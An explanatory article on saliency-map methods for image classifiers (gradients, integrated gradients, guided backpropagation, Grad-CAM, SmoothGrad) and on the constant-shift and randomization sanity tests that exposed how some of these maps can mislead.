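# Sanity checks for saliency maps, and what they show about correcting interpretability research

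## What saliency maps are, and how they were judged before the tests

A saliency map, which some researchers call an attribution map, is a heatmap that scores each part of a neural network's input, usually each pixel of an image, by how much it mattered to the network's output. An eye doctor might want one to see which spots on a retinal scan led a network to its diagnosis, or an engineer to find out why a network mistook a husky for a wolf. Between 2013 and 2017, several groups proposed methods for making these maps. Between 2017 and 2019, three tests showed that some of the most widely used methods could mislead, partly because of how the methods work and partly because of how people had been judging them.

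### The network and its gradient

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, as a list of pixel brightnesses, and picks a label for it from a fixed set. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives from the layer below. The multipliers in those sums are called weights, and they hold everything the network learns. They start out random, and training adjusts them over many labelled images (1.2 million in one standard collection) until the network labels most images correctly.

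The network's final layer computes one number for each label, called the class score, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Below, S(x) is the score of one chosen class on the image x.

Simple units between the weighted sums keep the network from reducing to a single weighted sum. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU with a negative input is off, and small changes to that input have no effect on the layers above.

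The gradient of the score is a list with one entry per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel got very slightly brighter while the others stayed the same. A procedure called backpropagation finds all the entries in a single pass from the score back to the pixels, so computing the gradient takes very little computation.

### The methods

The simplest saliency map is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argued for it from the linear case. If the score were just a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would tell you how important its pixel was. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

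gradient map = ∂S/∂x

The three researchers, then at Oxford, credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. To make their maps, they took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, and for colour images they used the largest value across the three colour channels.

Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and they can miss inputs that matter, a known problem called saturation. For example, the output of the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map assigns no importance to the only input, even though increasing it from 0 raised the output.

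Gradient × input multiplies the gradient map by the image, pixel by pixel:

gradient × input = x × ∂S/∂x

In *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues explained gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the pixel went to zero. They used it mainly as a baseline to compare with their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Gradient × input does not fix saturation, since a zero gradient stays zero after multiplication.

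Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, starts from the score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. At each unit, the method divides that unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that in a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient × input when the bias terms are included.

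Integrated gradients came from Google in March 2017. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by choosing a reference image x′ that stands for "nothing there", typically all black, and averaging the gradient over the straight line from x′ to x:

integrated gradients = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral. In the saturated example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1. The entries always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

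A two-pixel image shows how the three formulas relate. Let f = 2·x1 − x2, and take the input (1, 1), where f = 1. The gradient map is (2, −1). Gradient × input multiplies both entries by 1, so it gives the same map. For integrated gradients from a reference of (0, 0), the gradient is constant along the path, so its average is (2, −1) and the result is again (2, −1), which sums to 1 as completeness requires. The three maps agree partly because both pixels equal 1. At (3, 1) the gradient map is still (2, −1), but the other two methods both give (6, −1).

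Guided backpropagation is older, and it alters the gradient in a different way. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper from the University of Freiburg, wanted to see what the upper layers of a network respond to, and changed what happens at each ReLU during the backward sweep. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a unit that was off. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, blocks it wherever the backward signal is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it in both cases. If R is the signal arriving at a unit from above and a is the unit's activation, then:

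signal passed down = R if R > 0 and a > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation does not produce a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues noted. If each pixel in the example passes through a ReLU, so that f = 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), the score at (1, 1) is still 1 and the gradient map is still (2, −1). Guided backpropagation instead gives (2, 0), which omits the second pixel's evidence against the class.

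Grad-CAM works higher up. Many image classifiers are convolutional, which means that their layers slide small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid recording where its pattern turned up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, working at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech, took the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the last such layer, on the reasoning that these still keep track of position but already respond to things like object parts. Each map gets a weight, the average of the score's gradient over the cells of that map, and then:

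αₖ = average over cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ

Grad-CAM = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Grad-CAM's final ReLU keeps only regions with a positive influence on the class score. For some common networks the grid is just 14 by 14 cells, so the map shows roughly where a cat is but not details such as its stripes. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by enlarging the grid to the size of the image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

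SmoothGrad, from another Google group in June 2017, is a wrapper that fits around any of the gradient-based methods. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that gradient maps look noisy because the gradient itself jumps about over tiny distances. They moved an image by an amount too small to see, and the derivative for a single pixel swung widely on the way. So they added random noise to the image n times, made a map M for each copy, and took the average:

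SmoothGrad = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the brightness range gave them the best-looking results, and beyond about 50 copies they saw little change.

### Why there is no correct map to compare with

When a saliency map highlights scattered pixels that seem unrelated to the object, the network may rely on those pixels, or the method may misrepresent the network. Smilkov and colleagues raised this doubt about noisy gradient maps but could not settle it. Settling it would require already knowing how the network reaches its decision. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that this is what the maps are meant to explain.

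Missing information is only part of the problem, because "how much it mattered" has no single meaning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a method must assign one number to each pixel but has only a single prediction to fit, so infinitely many maps fit equally well. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example in which f is the smaller of x1 and x2, the input is (1, 3) and the reference is (0, 0), so the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is smaller along the whole path. The Shapley–Shubik method, a cost-sharing rule from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order, averages the results, and gives each input ½. Both answers add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

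They addressed this by setting requirements in advance. If changing one input from its reference value changes the prediction, that input should get some credit (sensitivity). Two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same map (implementation invariance). The gradient map and guided backpropagation fail the first requirement, and LRP and DeepLIFT fail the second. Such requirements rule out some methods, but Wang and colleagues caution that an explanation that meets them all may still not be meaningful or useful.

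### How people judged maps in 2017

Researchers mostly judged saliency maps by looking at them. Springenberg and colleagues recommended guided backpropagation because its pictures were sharper and cleaner than those of other methods. Smilkov and colleagues said that, since there was no ground truth, they would follow earlier papers and inspect the maps for two qualities. The first was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object rather than the background. The second was discriminativity, meaning that in a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, for example, the map for "monkey" should highlight the monkey. They looked at a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad more coherent than the gradient map and integrated gradients.

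Judging maps by eye favors those that look plausible. But a map can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes, and the reverse is also possible. Multiplying the gradients by the input gives crisper pictures, but Smilkov and colleagues warned that the crispness may come from the photograph, since a black-and-white edge in the image can put an edge in the map where the gradients have none. They also found that display choices unrelated to the network, such as whether to take absolute values or where to cap the brightest pixels, had a large effect on the impression a map made.

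User studies made visual judgments of the maps more systematic. Selvaraju and colleagues recruited people online and found that Guided Grad-CAM was better than guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional method at showing which class a map was about. It also helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both had made the same prediction. This second result is evidence that the maps carried some information from the networks, since they could not have helped otherwise. But two networks can differ in their layout as well as in what they learned in training, and the study could not show which difference the users were picking up.

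Others scored maps by whether they covered the object. Simonyan and colleagues turned gradient maps into bounding boxes and entered them in the localization task of a 2013 image-recognition challenge. Their error was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, though they had not trained on object positions. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar test on a later edition of the data. Counting only the network's first guess, Grad-CAM boxes had 56.5% error and gradient-map boxes 61.1%. They also used the pointing game, which checks whether the hottest spot on a map lands on the object.

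These scores are objective, but they measure how well a map matches a person's idea of where the evidence should be. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that integrated gradients on a picture of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf, which may well have been useful to the network. If a network tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, as in a real case that Wang and colleagues cite, an accurate map would highlight the snow and get a lower bounding-box score for doing so.

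Deleting pixels comes closest to testing the network itself. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image to see which ones the classifier's output depended on. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) used the idea to check a gradient map for an image of a camera, in which most of the brightest pixels lay outside the camera. Blacking out regions to the left of and above the camera and recomputing the gradients still left most of the bright pixels outside it. Samek and colleagues had proposed a general version in 2015, which scrambles the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's score falls.

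But a photograph with scrambled or blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because important evidence is gone or because the image is unfamiliar to the network. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated the side effects of altering the image from faults in the network or the method, so they turned to axioms.

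One experiment came close to checking saliency maps against a known answer. Shrikumar and colleagues generated artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters and trained a network to pick out those that contained both of two short patterns. Gradient × input missed one of the patterns, while DeepLIFT found both. But the researchers knew only which patterns defined the task. The network performed well but imperfectly, and it could have been solving the task some other way.

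### The three tests, and what "outside" means

Kindermans and colleagues introduced the first test, the constant-shift test, in November 2017. It shifts every input by the same amount, cancels the shift inside the network, and checks whether the map changes even though the model's behaviour has not. The randomization tests followed in October 2018. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, compared maps for trained networks with maps for networks with scrambled weights or training labels. The third test, remove and retrain (ROAR), dates from 2018 to 2019. It deletes pixels, as earlier evaluations did, but trains the network from scratch on the damaged images before measuring the loss of accuracy.

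Here, an "outside" correction is one made by people who did not author the method, even if they work for the same employer as those who did. Google researchers wrote integrated gradients, and other Google researchers, with colleagues in Berlin and Berkeley, wrote the first two tests, so the correction of integrated gradients came from outside. The correction of SmoothGrad came partly from within, because Been Kim was an author of SmoothGrad and of both the constant-shift and randomization papers.

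## The constant-shift test: maps that change when the model does not (2017)

The constant-shift test compares two networks that behave identically by construction, so it doesn't need a correct map. Kindermans and colleagues used it to argue for what they called input invariance, the requirement that a saliency method be only as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is. A shift that doesn't affect the model should therefore leave the map unchanged. They presented their paper at a NIPS workshop in 2017, and Springer published it in a book on explainable AI in 2019.

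### Cancelling a shift inside the network

The numbers that represent brightness are a convention. One programmer may store black as 0 and white as 1, while another stores black as −1 and white as 0. Changing the first layer's biases, the constants each unit adds to its weighted sum, is enough to adapt a trained network from one encoding to the other.

Take a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b, so that its value before the ReLU is w·x + b. Add the same list of numbers m to every image, and change the bias to b − w·m. Then:

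w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The unit produces the same value as before for every image, so the later layers receive the same numbers and the class score stays the same. The gradient also stays the same, because the weights have not changed and the same ReLUs are on.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, w = (2, −1), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), so the score is 1. Subtracting 1 from every pixel means m = (−1, −1). The new image is (0, 0) and the new bias is 0 − (−2 + 1) = 1, so the score is still 0 + 1 = 1. The gradient map is (2, −1) in both cases. Gradient × input changes from (2, −1) to (0, 0), because the new image is all zeros. Integrated gradients with a reference image of zeros changes in the same way, because the new image is identical to the reference.

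A completeness check does not reveal the problem. The entries of each map correctly add up to the input's score minus the reference's score, which is 1 before the shift and 0 after it.

Integrated gradients gives the same map before and after the shift if the reference is the darkest pixel value in the data. If the original images run from 0 to 1, that value is 0 before the shift and −1 after it. In both cases, the image differs from the reference by (1, 1) and the map is (2, −1).

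A general rule covers all of these cases. If f₁ is the original network and f₂ the adjusted one, then f₂(p) = f₁(p − m) for any input p. Putting this into the formula for integrated gradients gives:

IG for f₂ at x + m with reference r = IG for f₁ at x with reference r − m

So leaving the reference at zero while shifting the data amounts to changing the reference. In the example, r − m is (1, 1), which is white on the original scale, so a reference that represented a black image before the shift represents a white one after it.

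### The MNIST experiment

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits in white on black. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units for 10 passes through the data. They then moved the encoding from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and adjusted the biases to make a second network. Both networks classified 98.3% of the images correctly.

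The paper calls this network convolutional in one place but describes a fully connected one, in which each unit has its own bias and its own weight for every input. The difference matters for the test because a convolutional filter uses the same bias at every position in the image, so it can cancel a uniform shift (except perhaps at the edges) but not one that varies from place to place.

The experiment also included deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017. It passes the score back layer by layer, as LRP does, and divides each unit's share according to how far its inputs are from a reference point. With a reference point of zero, it is the same as LRP's basic rule. With a reference point based on how the unit's inputs vary across the data, it becomes PatternAttribution. The related method PatternNet uses the same statistics to estimate which part of the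 input a unit responds to.

| Method | Uniform shift | Patterned shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | unchanged | unchanged, by the derivation |
| Guided backpropagation | unchanged | unchanged, by the derivation |
| PatternNet | unchanged | unchanged, by the derivation |
| Gradient × input | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, darkest value as reference | unchanged | changed |
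| LRP (deep Taylor decomposition, zero reference point) | changed | changed |
| PatternAttribution | unchanged | unchanged |

SmoothGrad gave the same verdict as whichever method it was wrapped around, since averaging many maps does not remove an error they share.

After the shift, gradient × input can give a misleading map of a digit, even though the classifier works exactly as before. The brightest pixels of the pen stroke now have the value 0, so they get no credit. The black background pixels now have the value −1, so each one's credit is its gradient with the sign reversed.

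### Planting a picture in the map

The derivation still holds when m varies from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues also added an image of a checkered box to every digit and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The box showed up in the maps from gradient × input, LRP, and integrated gradients with either reference. Using the darkest value as the reference does not remove the box, because that value is one number for the whole image and subtracting it leaves the pattern in place.

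They then worked backwards from a picture they wanted to see. If s is the desired map for one particular image x, and division is pixel by pixel, the shift is:

m = s / (∂f₁/∂x) − x

Multiplying the gradient by the shifted image x + m then gives s. In the two-pixel example, suppose the desired map s is (0, 3). The shift is (0/2 − 1, 3/(−1) − 1) = (−1, −4), the shifted image is (0, −3), and the new bias is −2. The score is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, the same as before the shift. But gradient × input now gives (0, 3), so the second pixel appears to be the only evidence for the class, although it originally counted against the class.

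The real experiment used a hand-drawn cat as the shift, limited to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit would stay visible. Without the limit, the map would have shown only the cat. Gradient × input, LRP and both versions of integrated gradients produced a visible cat as the explanation for a digit, but PatternAttribution did not.

Someone would have to control the data processing to do this deliberately, and anyone who looked at the map would notice the cat. Kindermans and colleagues were more worried about audio and language, where a person cannot easily see that a map is wrong, and about medicine, where a wrong map can do harm.

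They proposed normalizing the data before computing the maps to undo the shift. For example, subtracting each pixel's average over the dataset removes any constant m, because m raises that average by exactly m. Subtracting a single average for the whole image would remove only a uniform shift. They did not present normalization as a general solution, since it might not undo other transformations, and they asked for research on how to choose reliable reference points without case-by-case fixes.

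### Whether a changed map is a wrong map

Sundararajan and colleagues defined attribution in integrated gradients relative to a reference image from the start, reasoning that people who blame something for an outcome compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For object recognition they recommended a black image as the reference. With that reference, the method passes the constant-shift test if "black" means the darkest value in the current encoding. If attribution is a comparison, as they argued, then changing the reference changes what is being compared, and a different map is correct.

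Suppose a model's score rises by 1 for every degree Celsius, and today it is 20 °C. With a reference of 0 °C, temperature gets a credit of 20. If the same model is rewritten to take Fahrenheit, today's temperature is 68 °F and the score rises by 5/9 per degree. With the reference converted to 32 °F, the credit is still 36 × 5/9 = 20. If someone leaves the reference at the number 0, the credit is about 37.8. That is correct relative to 0 °F, or about −17.8 °C, so the mistake is treating 0 °F and 0 °C as the same temperature.

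Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, used the two temperature scales to explain a requirement they called affine scale invariance. If a feature's units or zero point change, and the model, the input and the reference all change to match, the credit should stay the same. This is one of five conditions that, under some technical assumptions, only integrated gradients satisfies. Before the constant-shift test, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) had already proved, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, that a family of methods including the one behind integrated gradients meets this requirement. Neither paper was a reply to the test, but together they contain the main defence against it.

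*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) replied directly to this experiment. Tan reran it and argued that it was unfair to compare a black reference, which shifts with the data, with a zero reference that stays fixed. When Tan shifted the zero reference by the same amount as the images, the map did not change.

Tan also reported that moving the reference did not help when the shift was a cross-shaped pattern, and concluded that such a shift in effect creates a new model. This seems to conflict with the rule above, which holds for any m that the biases cancel. Tan's argument relies on a curve of the network's uncertainty over images with the same value in every pixel. A reference that contains a cross is not such an image, so the curve cannot rule out a matching path. If the network was convolutional, its shared biases could not have cancelled the cross, which would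 also explain the changed map.

The defence works well for integrated gradients with a zero reference, where the map changes because the reference no longer means what it did. It works less well for gradient × input, which has no reference for a user to change. A reader of such a map has no reason to suspect that it depends on which brightness is stored as 0. The cat is also harder to dismiss, because someone who follows the advice to use a black image, and takes the darkest value in the data, will still get a cat. In principle they should have added the cat to the reference, but they could do so only if they knew it was there.

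The experiment shows that you can't interpret an integrated gradients map without knowing what the reference image means in the network's input encoding, and that a reasonable rule for choosing a reference can fail. It does not show that integrated gradients misrepresents the network.

### Choosing a reference

If the reference is part of the question, someone has to choose it, and later work has mostly found this difficult. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that every choice assumes something about what it means for a feature to be missing. In one example, a medical model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the reference is also 0, integrated gradients gives blood sugar no importance, although that level would be fatal. Likewise, in images, a black reference gives no importance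 to the black parts of a killer whale.

They compared several alternatives, including a blurred copy of the image, random noise, and the image farthest from the original in pixel values. All of them have problems. The farthest image, for example, contains a lot of information about the original, so it is a poor way to represent missing information. They also tried expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many references drawn from the training data. When they deleted the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 test images, references drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did well, as did the blurred reference. The blurred reference did especially well when they deleted pixels by blurring them, so part of a reference's score may come from how the test removes information. They did not name a best reference.

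Tan's own proposal has a similar weakness. It uses the input on which the network's prediction is most uncertain as the reference. On one MNIST network this scored 0.321 on a deletion test, compared with 0.272 for a reference of zeros, 0.250 for a black reference and 0.010 for a random map. But the test replaced deleted pixels with values from Tan's reference image, which may have favoured Tan's method.

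The 2017 experiment tried only constant references, so it could not show one advantage of expected gradients. If the references come from the shifted data, each one includes m, and by the rule above the map stays the same for any constant shift. The checkered box and the cat would both disappear, and a user would not need to know that the data had been shifted. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the average takes more samples to settle, so the method needs more computation.

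Sundararajan and Najmi saw some value in leaving the choice of reference open. If a bank refuses someone a loan, an explanation based on their age is of little use to them. Choosing a reference applicant of the same age removes age from the explanation and leaves factors the person could change, such as not having a high school diploma. Sundararajan and Najmi accepted that this puts a burden on whoever chooses the reference and interprets the result, and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

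Researchers were still working on how to choose a reference nearly a decade after the test. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) tries to give practical advice. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews other approaches, including a particle-physics study that averaged over background events instead of using zeros, and proposes defining the reference through the network's predicted probabilities rather than in pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats dependence on the reference as mathematically necessary, because there is no difference in score to divide up until a reference is chosen. It also points out that a straight path from a reference of zeros can start in a region with no training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

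### What a pass is worth

PatternAttribution was the only method in the group that multiplies by a reference difference and still passed everything. Kindermans, the lead author, had published it earlier in 2017 with several of his co-authors on the test. This does not make the result wrong, and the reason the method passed is easy to check. It uses the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output, which depends only on how they vary around their averages, so adding a constant to the inputs has no effect. But the comparison was uneven, because PatternAttribution could adapt to the shifted data, while the constant references could not adapt to a patterned shift.

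The choice of transformation also affects which methods pass. Suppose the first pixel is stored on a scale ten times as large, instead of being shifted, and its weight is divided by 10. The input (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), the weights become (0.2, −1), and the score is still 1. Gradient × input is (2, −1) before and after. The gradient map changes from (2, −1) to (0.2, −1), so the second pixel now looks more important than the first. Under a rescaling test, the gradient map would fail and gradient × input would pass, the reverse of the 2017 result. Rescaling a single pixel is artificial, but rescaling one column in a table of patient data is ordinary, such as when height is recorded in centimetres instead of metres. Kindermans and colleagues claimed only that at least one transformation breaks many methods, and their experiment supports that.

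Passing the test also does not mean that a map reflects what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation passes because its maps depend on the weights and on which ReLUs are on, and the shift changes neither. But in the randomization tests of 2018, its maps barely changed even when the weights were random.

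## The randomization tests: maps that survive scrambled weights and labels (2018)

The randomization tests reverse the logic of the constant-shift test. They destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues presented them in a spotlight paper at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in December 2018.

### The reasoning behind the tests

Randomization tests come from statistics. To check whether a drug worked, a researcher can shuffle the records of which patients took it and see how large a difference between the groups arises by chance. If the real difference is no larger, it is not evidence for the drug. Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea to saliency maps by comparing the map for a trained network with the map for a network of the same design that had random weights or had learned from random labels. If the two maps look alike,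 whatever a person sees in the first did not come from what the network learned.

"Sanity checks for saliency maps" frames its tests in terms of invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave a method's maps the same. Every method has some, and an invariance matters only if it conflicts with what the map is used for. An engineer who wants to know why a network mistook a husky for a wolf is looking for a fault in the weights, and a map that would look the same with any other weights cannot help find it. Similarly, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those maps could not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

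In a linear model, the gradient map is the list of weights, so changing the weights always changes the map. For deep networks, researchers have to test by experiment whether new weights produce a new map.

### Resetting the weights

The parameter randomization test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues first randomized all the weights at once. They also randomized them in a cascade, starting with the output layer and adding the next layer down until all the weights were random, and computed a new map at each stage. In a third version, they randomized one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights.

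The cascade starts at the top because a network's upper layers represent things like object classes, while its lower layers respond to simpler patterns. Resetting the output layer alone turns the class score into a random mixture of features. The paper's main example is a photograph of a junco, a small North American bird. After the first stage, the network no longer has a meaningful junco score, even though every layer below is intact, so a map meant to explain that score should change immediately. The single-layer resets show which layers a map depends on.

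"Sanity checks for saliency maps" used Inception v3 as its main network. This image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs, had the right label among its top five guesses for 93.9% of the test images. The paper randomized it block by block in 17 stages, including the biases and the variables that rescale the activations. Two much smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, learned the MNIST digits, with test accuracies of 99.2% and 98.7%. Networks of the same two designs learned Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothes. The random weights came from a normal distribution with its extremes cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

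### Measuring how alike two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye, but they were questioning that habit, so they also computed four similarity scores for each pair of maps.

Two of these are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each pixel's score with its place in the ranking and compares the rankings. If d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks, n is the number of pixels, and no pixels tie:

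rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the rankings agree, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. In a workshop version of the same study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) chose this measure because maps are mainly used to rank the parts of an input.

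"Sanity checks for saliency maps" reports the rank correlation between maps both with their signs and on their absolute values, which drop the information about whether a pixel counted for or against the class. For gradient × input, the two correlations can differ a lot. Suppose a four-pixel image (100, 50, 2, 1) has the gradient (0.3, −0.4, 0.5, −0.2) in the trained network and (−0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) after a reset. Gradient × input is then (30, −20, 1, −0.2) before the reset and (−40, −15, 0.4, 0.1) after it. Without signs, both maps rank the four pixels in the same order, so the correlation is 1. With signs, it is −0.2. The absolute values of the gradients alone have a correlation of only 0.2, so the perfect agreement comes from the image, which is the same both times.

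The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), comes from image processing. It moves a window, here five pixels wide, over both maps and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. The fourth correlates the two maps' histograms of gradients (HOGs), which record how strongly edges run in each direction within cells of 16 by 16 pixels. These gradients are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the map, not gradients of the class score. Both measures suit natural photographs, so Adebayo and colleagues used them only for ImageNet.

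"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise to find the score each similarity measure gives unrelated images. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. The paper set no cut-off for how similar two maps could be before a method failed, so each verdict is a judgement from the curves and the pictures together.

### What the resets did to the maps

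Gradient maps changed, and Adebayo and colleagues counted this as a pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the cascade of resets and found that every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified, including DeepLIFT, was sensitive to it. The rank correlation fell close to zero after the last layer was reset and stayed there. That study's SSIM scores were averaged over only 10 images, so they are less reliable than the correlations in the original.

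Grad-CAM also passed, although one of the four measures was evidence against it. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores clustered at the top of the range with those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, with large areas at zero, so most small windows look alike in any two maps. The conclusion that Grad-CAM passed is based more on the visible change in its maps than on this score.

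The similarity measures gave conflicting results for gradient × input and integrated gradients. In their maps of the junco photograph, a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of the network had random weights. The rank correlation without signs, SSIM and HOGs all reflected this similarity, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On Inception v3, the signed curves for gradient maps, gradient × input and integrated gradients coincided. By the signed measure, integrated gradients was therefore as sensitive to the weights as the gradient map, even though it still highlighted the same regions.

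Many heatmaps show only the size of each score. In an integrated gradients map displayed this way, the bird appears whether the network's weights are trained or random, so a viewer cannot tell the two networks apart. If the map shows positive and negative scores in different colours, randomizing the weights changes the colours, but a viewer who does not know what the right colours would be may not notice.

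Adebayo and colleagues checked where the similarity came from by removing the network. They multiplied ImageNet photographs separately by two unrelated random vectors and compared the results. The image dominated both products. The effect is strongest for images such as MNIST digits, where the background pixels are 0, so their product with the gradient is always 0.

The linear model gives the same result on paper. With a reference image of zeros, integrated gradients for f = w·x is x × w, pixel by pixel. If w is random, that is a noisy copy of the image, while the gradient map is noise alone. (The formula in the paper is x × w/2, because of an extra factor inside the integral. Completeness requires the entries to add up to w·x, so the half is a slip, but the argument does not depend on it.)

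Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the tests. In the conference version, Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from both "show no change regardless of model degradation", for every network and dataset. For example, guided backpropagation gave nearly indistinguishable maps for an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray and for the same network with completely random weights.

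The claim that guided backpropagation's map did not change at all was too strong. In an erratum published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues explained that the map does not depend on the weights of the higher layers but becomes distorted when the lower layers are random. The map for a fully random network still looked very much like the input image, which fits a 2018 theoretical result by Nie, Zhang and Patel that the method partly reconstructs the input. Adebayo and colleagues did not change their overall findings. The corrected result is nearly as bad for someone who wants to explain a prediction, because the network combines features into a decision in its higher layers.

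The conclusion about Guided Grad-CAM is less certain. Its maps are products of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, so they should be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' submission noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked the same, pixel for pixel, as the guided backpropagation maps, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero. The reviewer thought the Guided Grad-CAM maps were incorrect, but the published paper kept its conclusion about the method.

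### Training on shuffled labels

The data randomization test scrambles the training labels instead of the weights. The idea came from Zhang and colleagues, who had shown in 2017 that deep networks can easily fit random labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the labels in a training set, so that a picture of a 7 might have the label 2, and trained a new copy of the network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. On new images it did no better than guessing. The researchers then made maps of the same test images for this network and for one trained on the true labels.

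Unlike a network with random weights, a network trained this way has learned which arbitrary label goes with each training image, but nothing about what a 7 looks like in general. The test is therefore narrower than resetting the weights. It shows whether a map depends on the real relationship between images and labels, so a method could respond to every weight in the network and still fail. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not on ImageNet.

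Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so someone who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels could have found it plausible. Integrated gradients and gradient × input maps again changed mainly in sign and kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps, too, for legitimate explanations.

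One reviewer was not fully convinced by the reasoning, because the features that help a network memorize an image could be the same ones that help classify it. Even so, if a method produces similar maps for a network that guesses and one that works, the maps are a poor way to tell the two apart.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places in an image where the brightness changes sharply. It uses no model or training data, so its output cannot explain anything about a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for images of a junco, an ear of corn and a wheaten terrier, and it looked strikingly similar to some of them. The closest matches by SSIM came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which also responded least to the resets.

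The edge detector's output looks like an explanation because edges tend to fall on the main object in an image. In a photograph of a bird against a blurred background, most of the sharp edges belong to the bird. A person who expects the network to use the bird sees it in the map and takes this as confirmation, although the edge detector would produce the same map for a network that had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues warned of this risk of confirmation bias. The measures that researchers relied on in 2017 would not have caught it, because an edge map of a single object on a plain background is visually coherent and would probably locate the object quite well with a bounding box.

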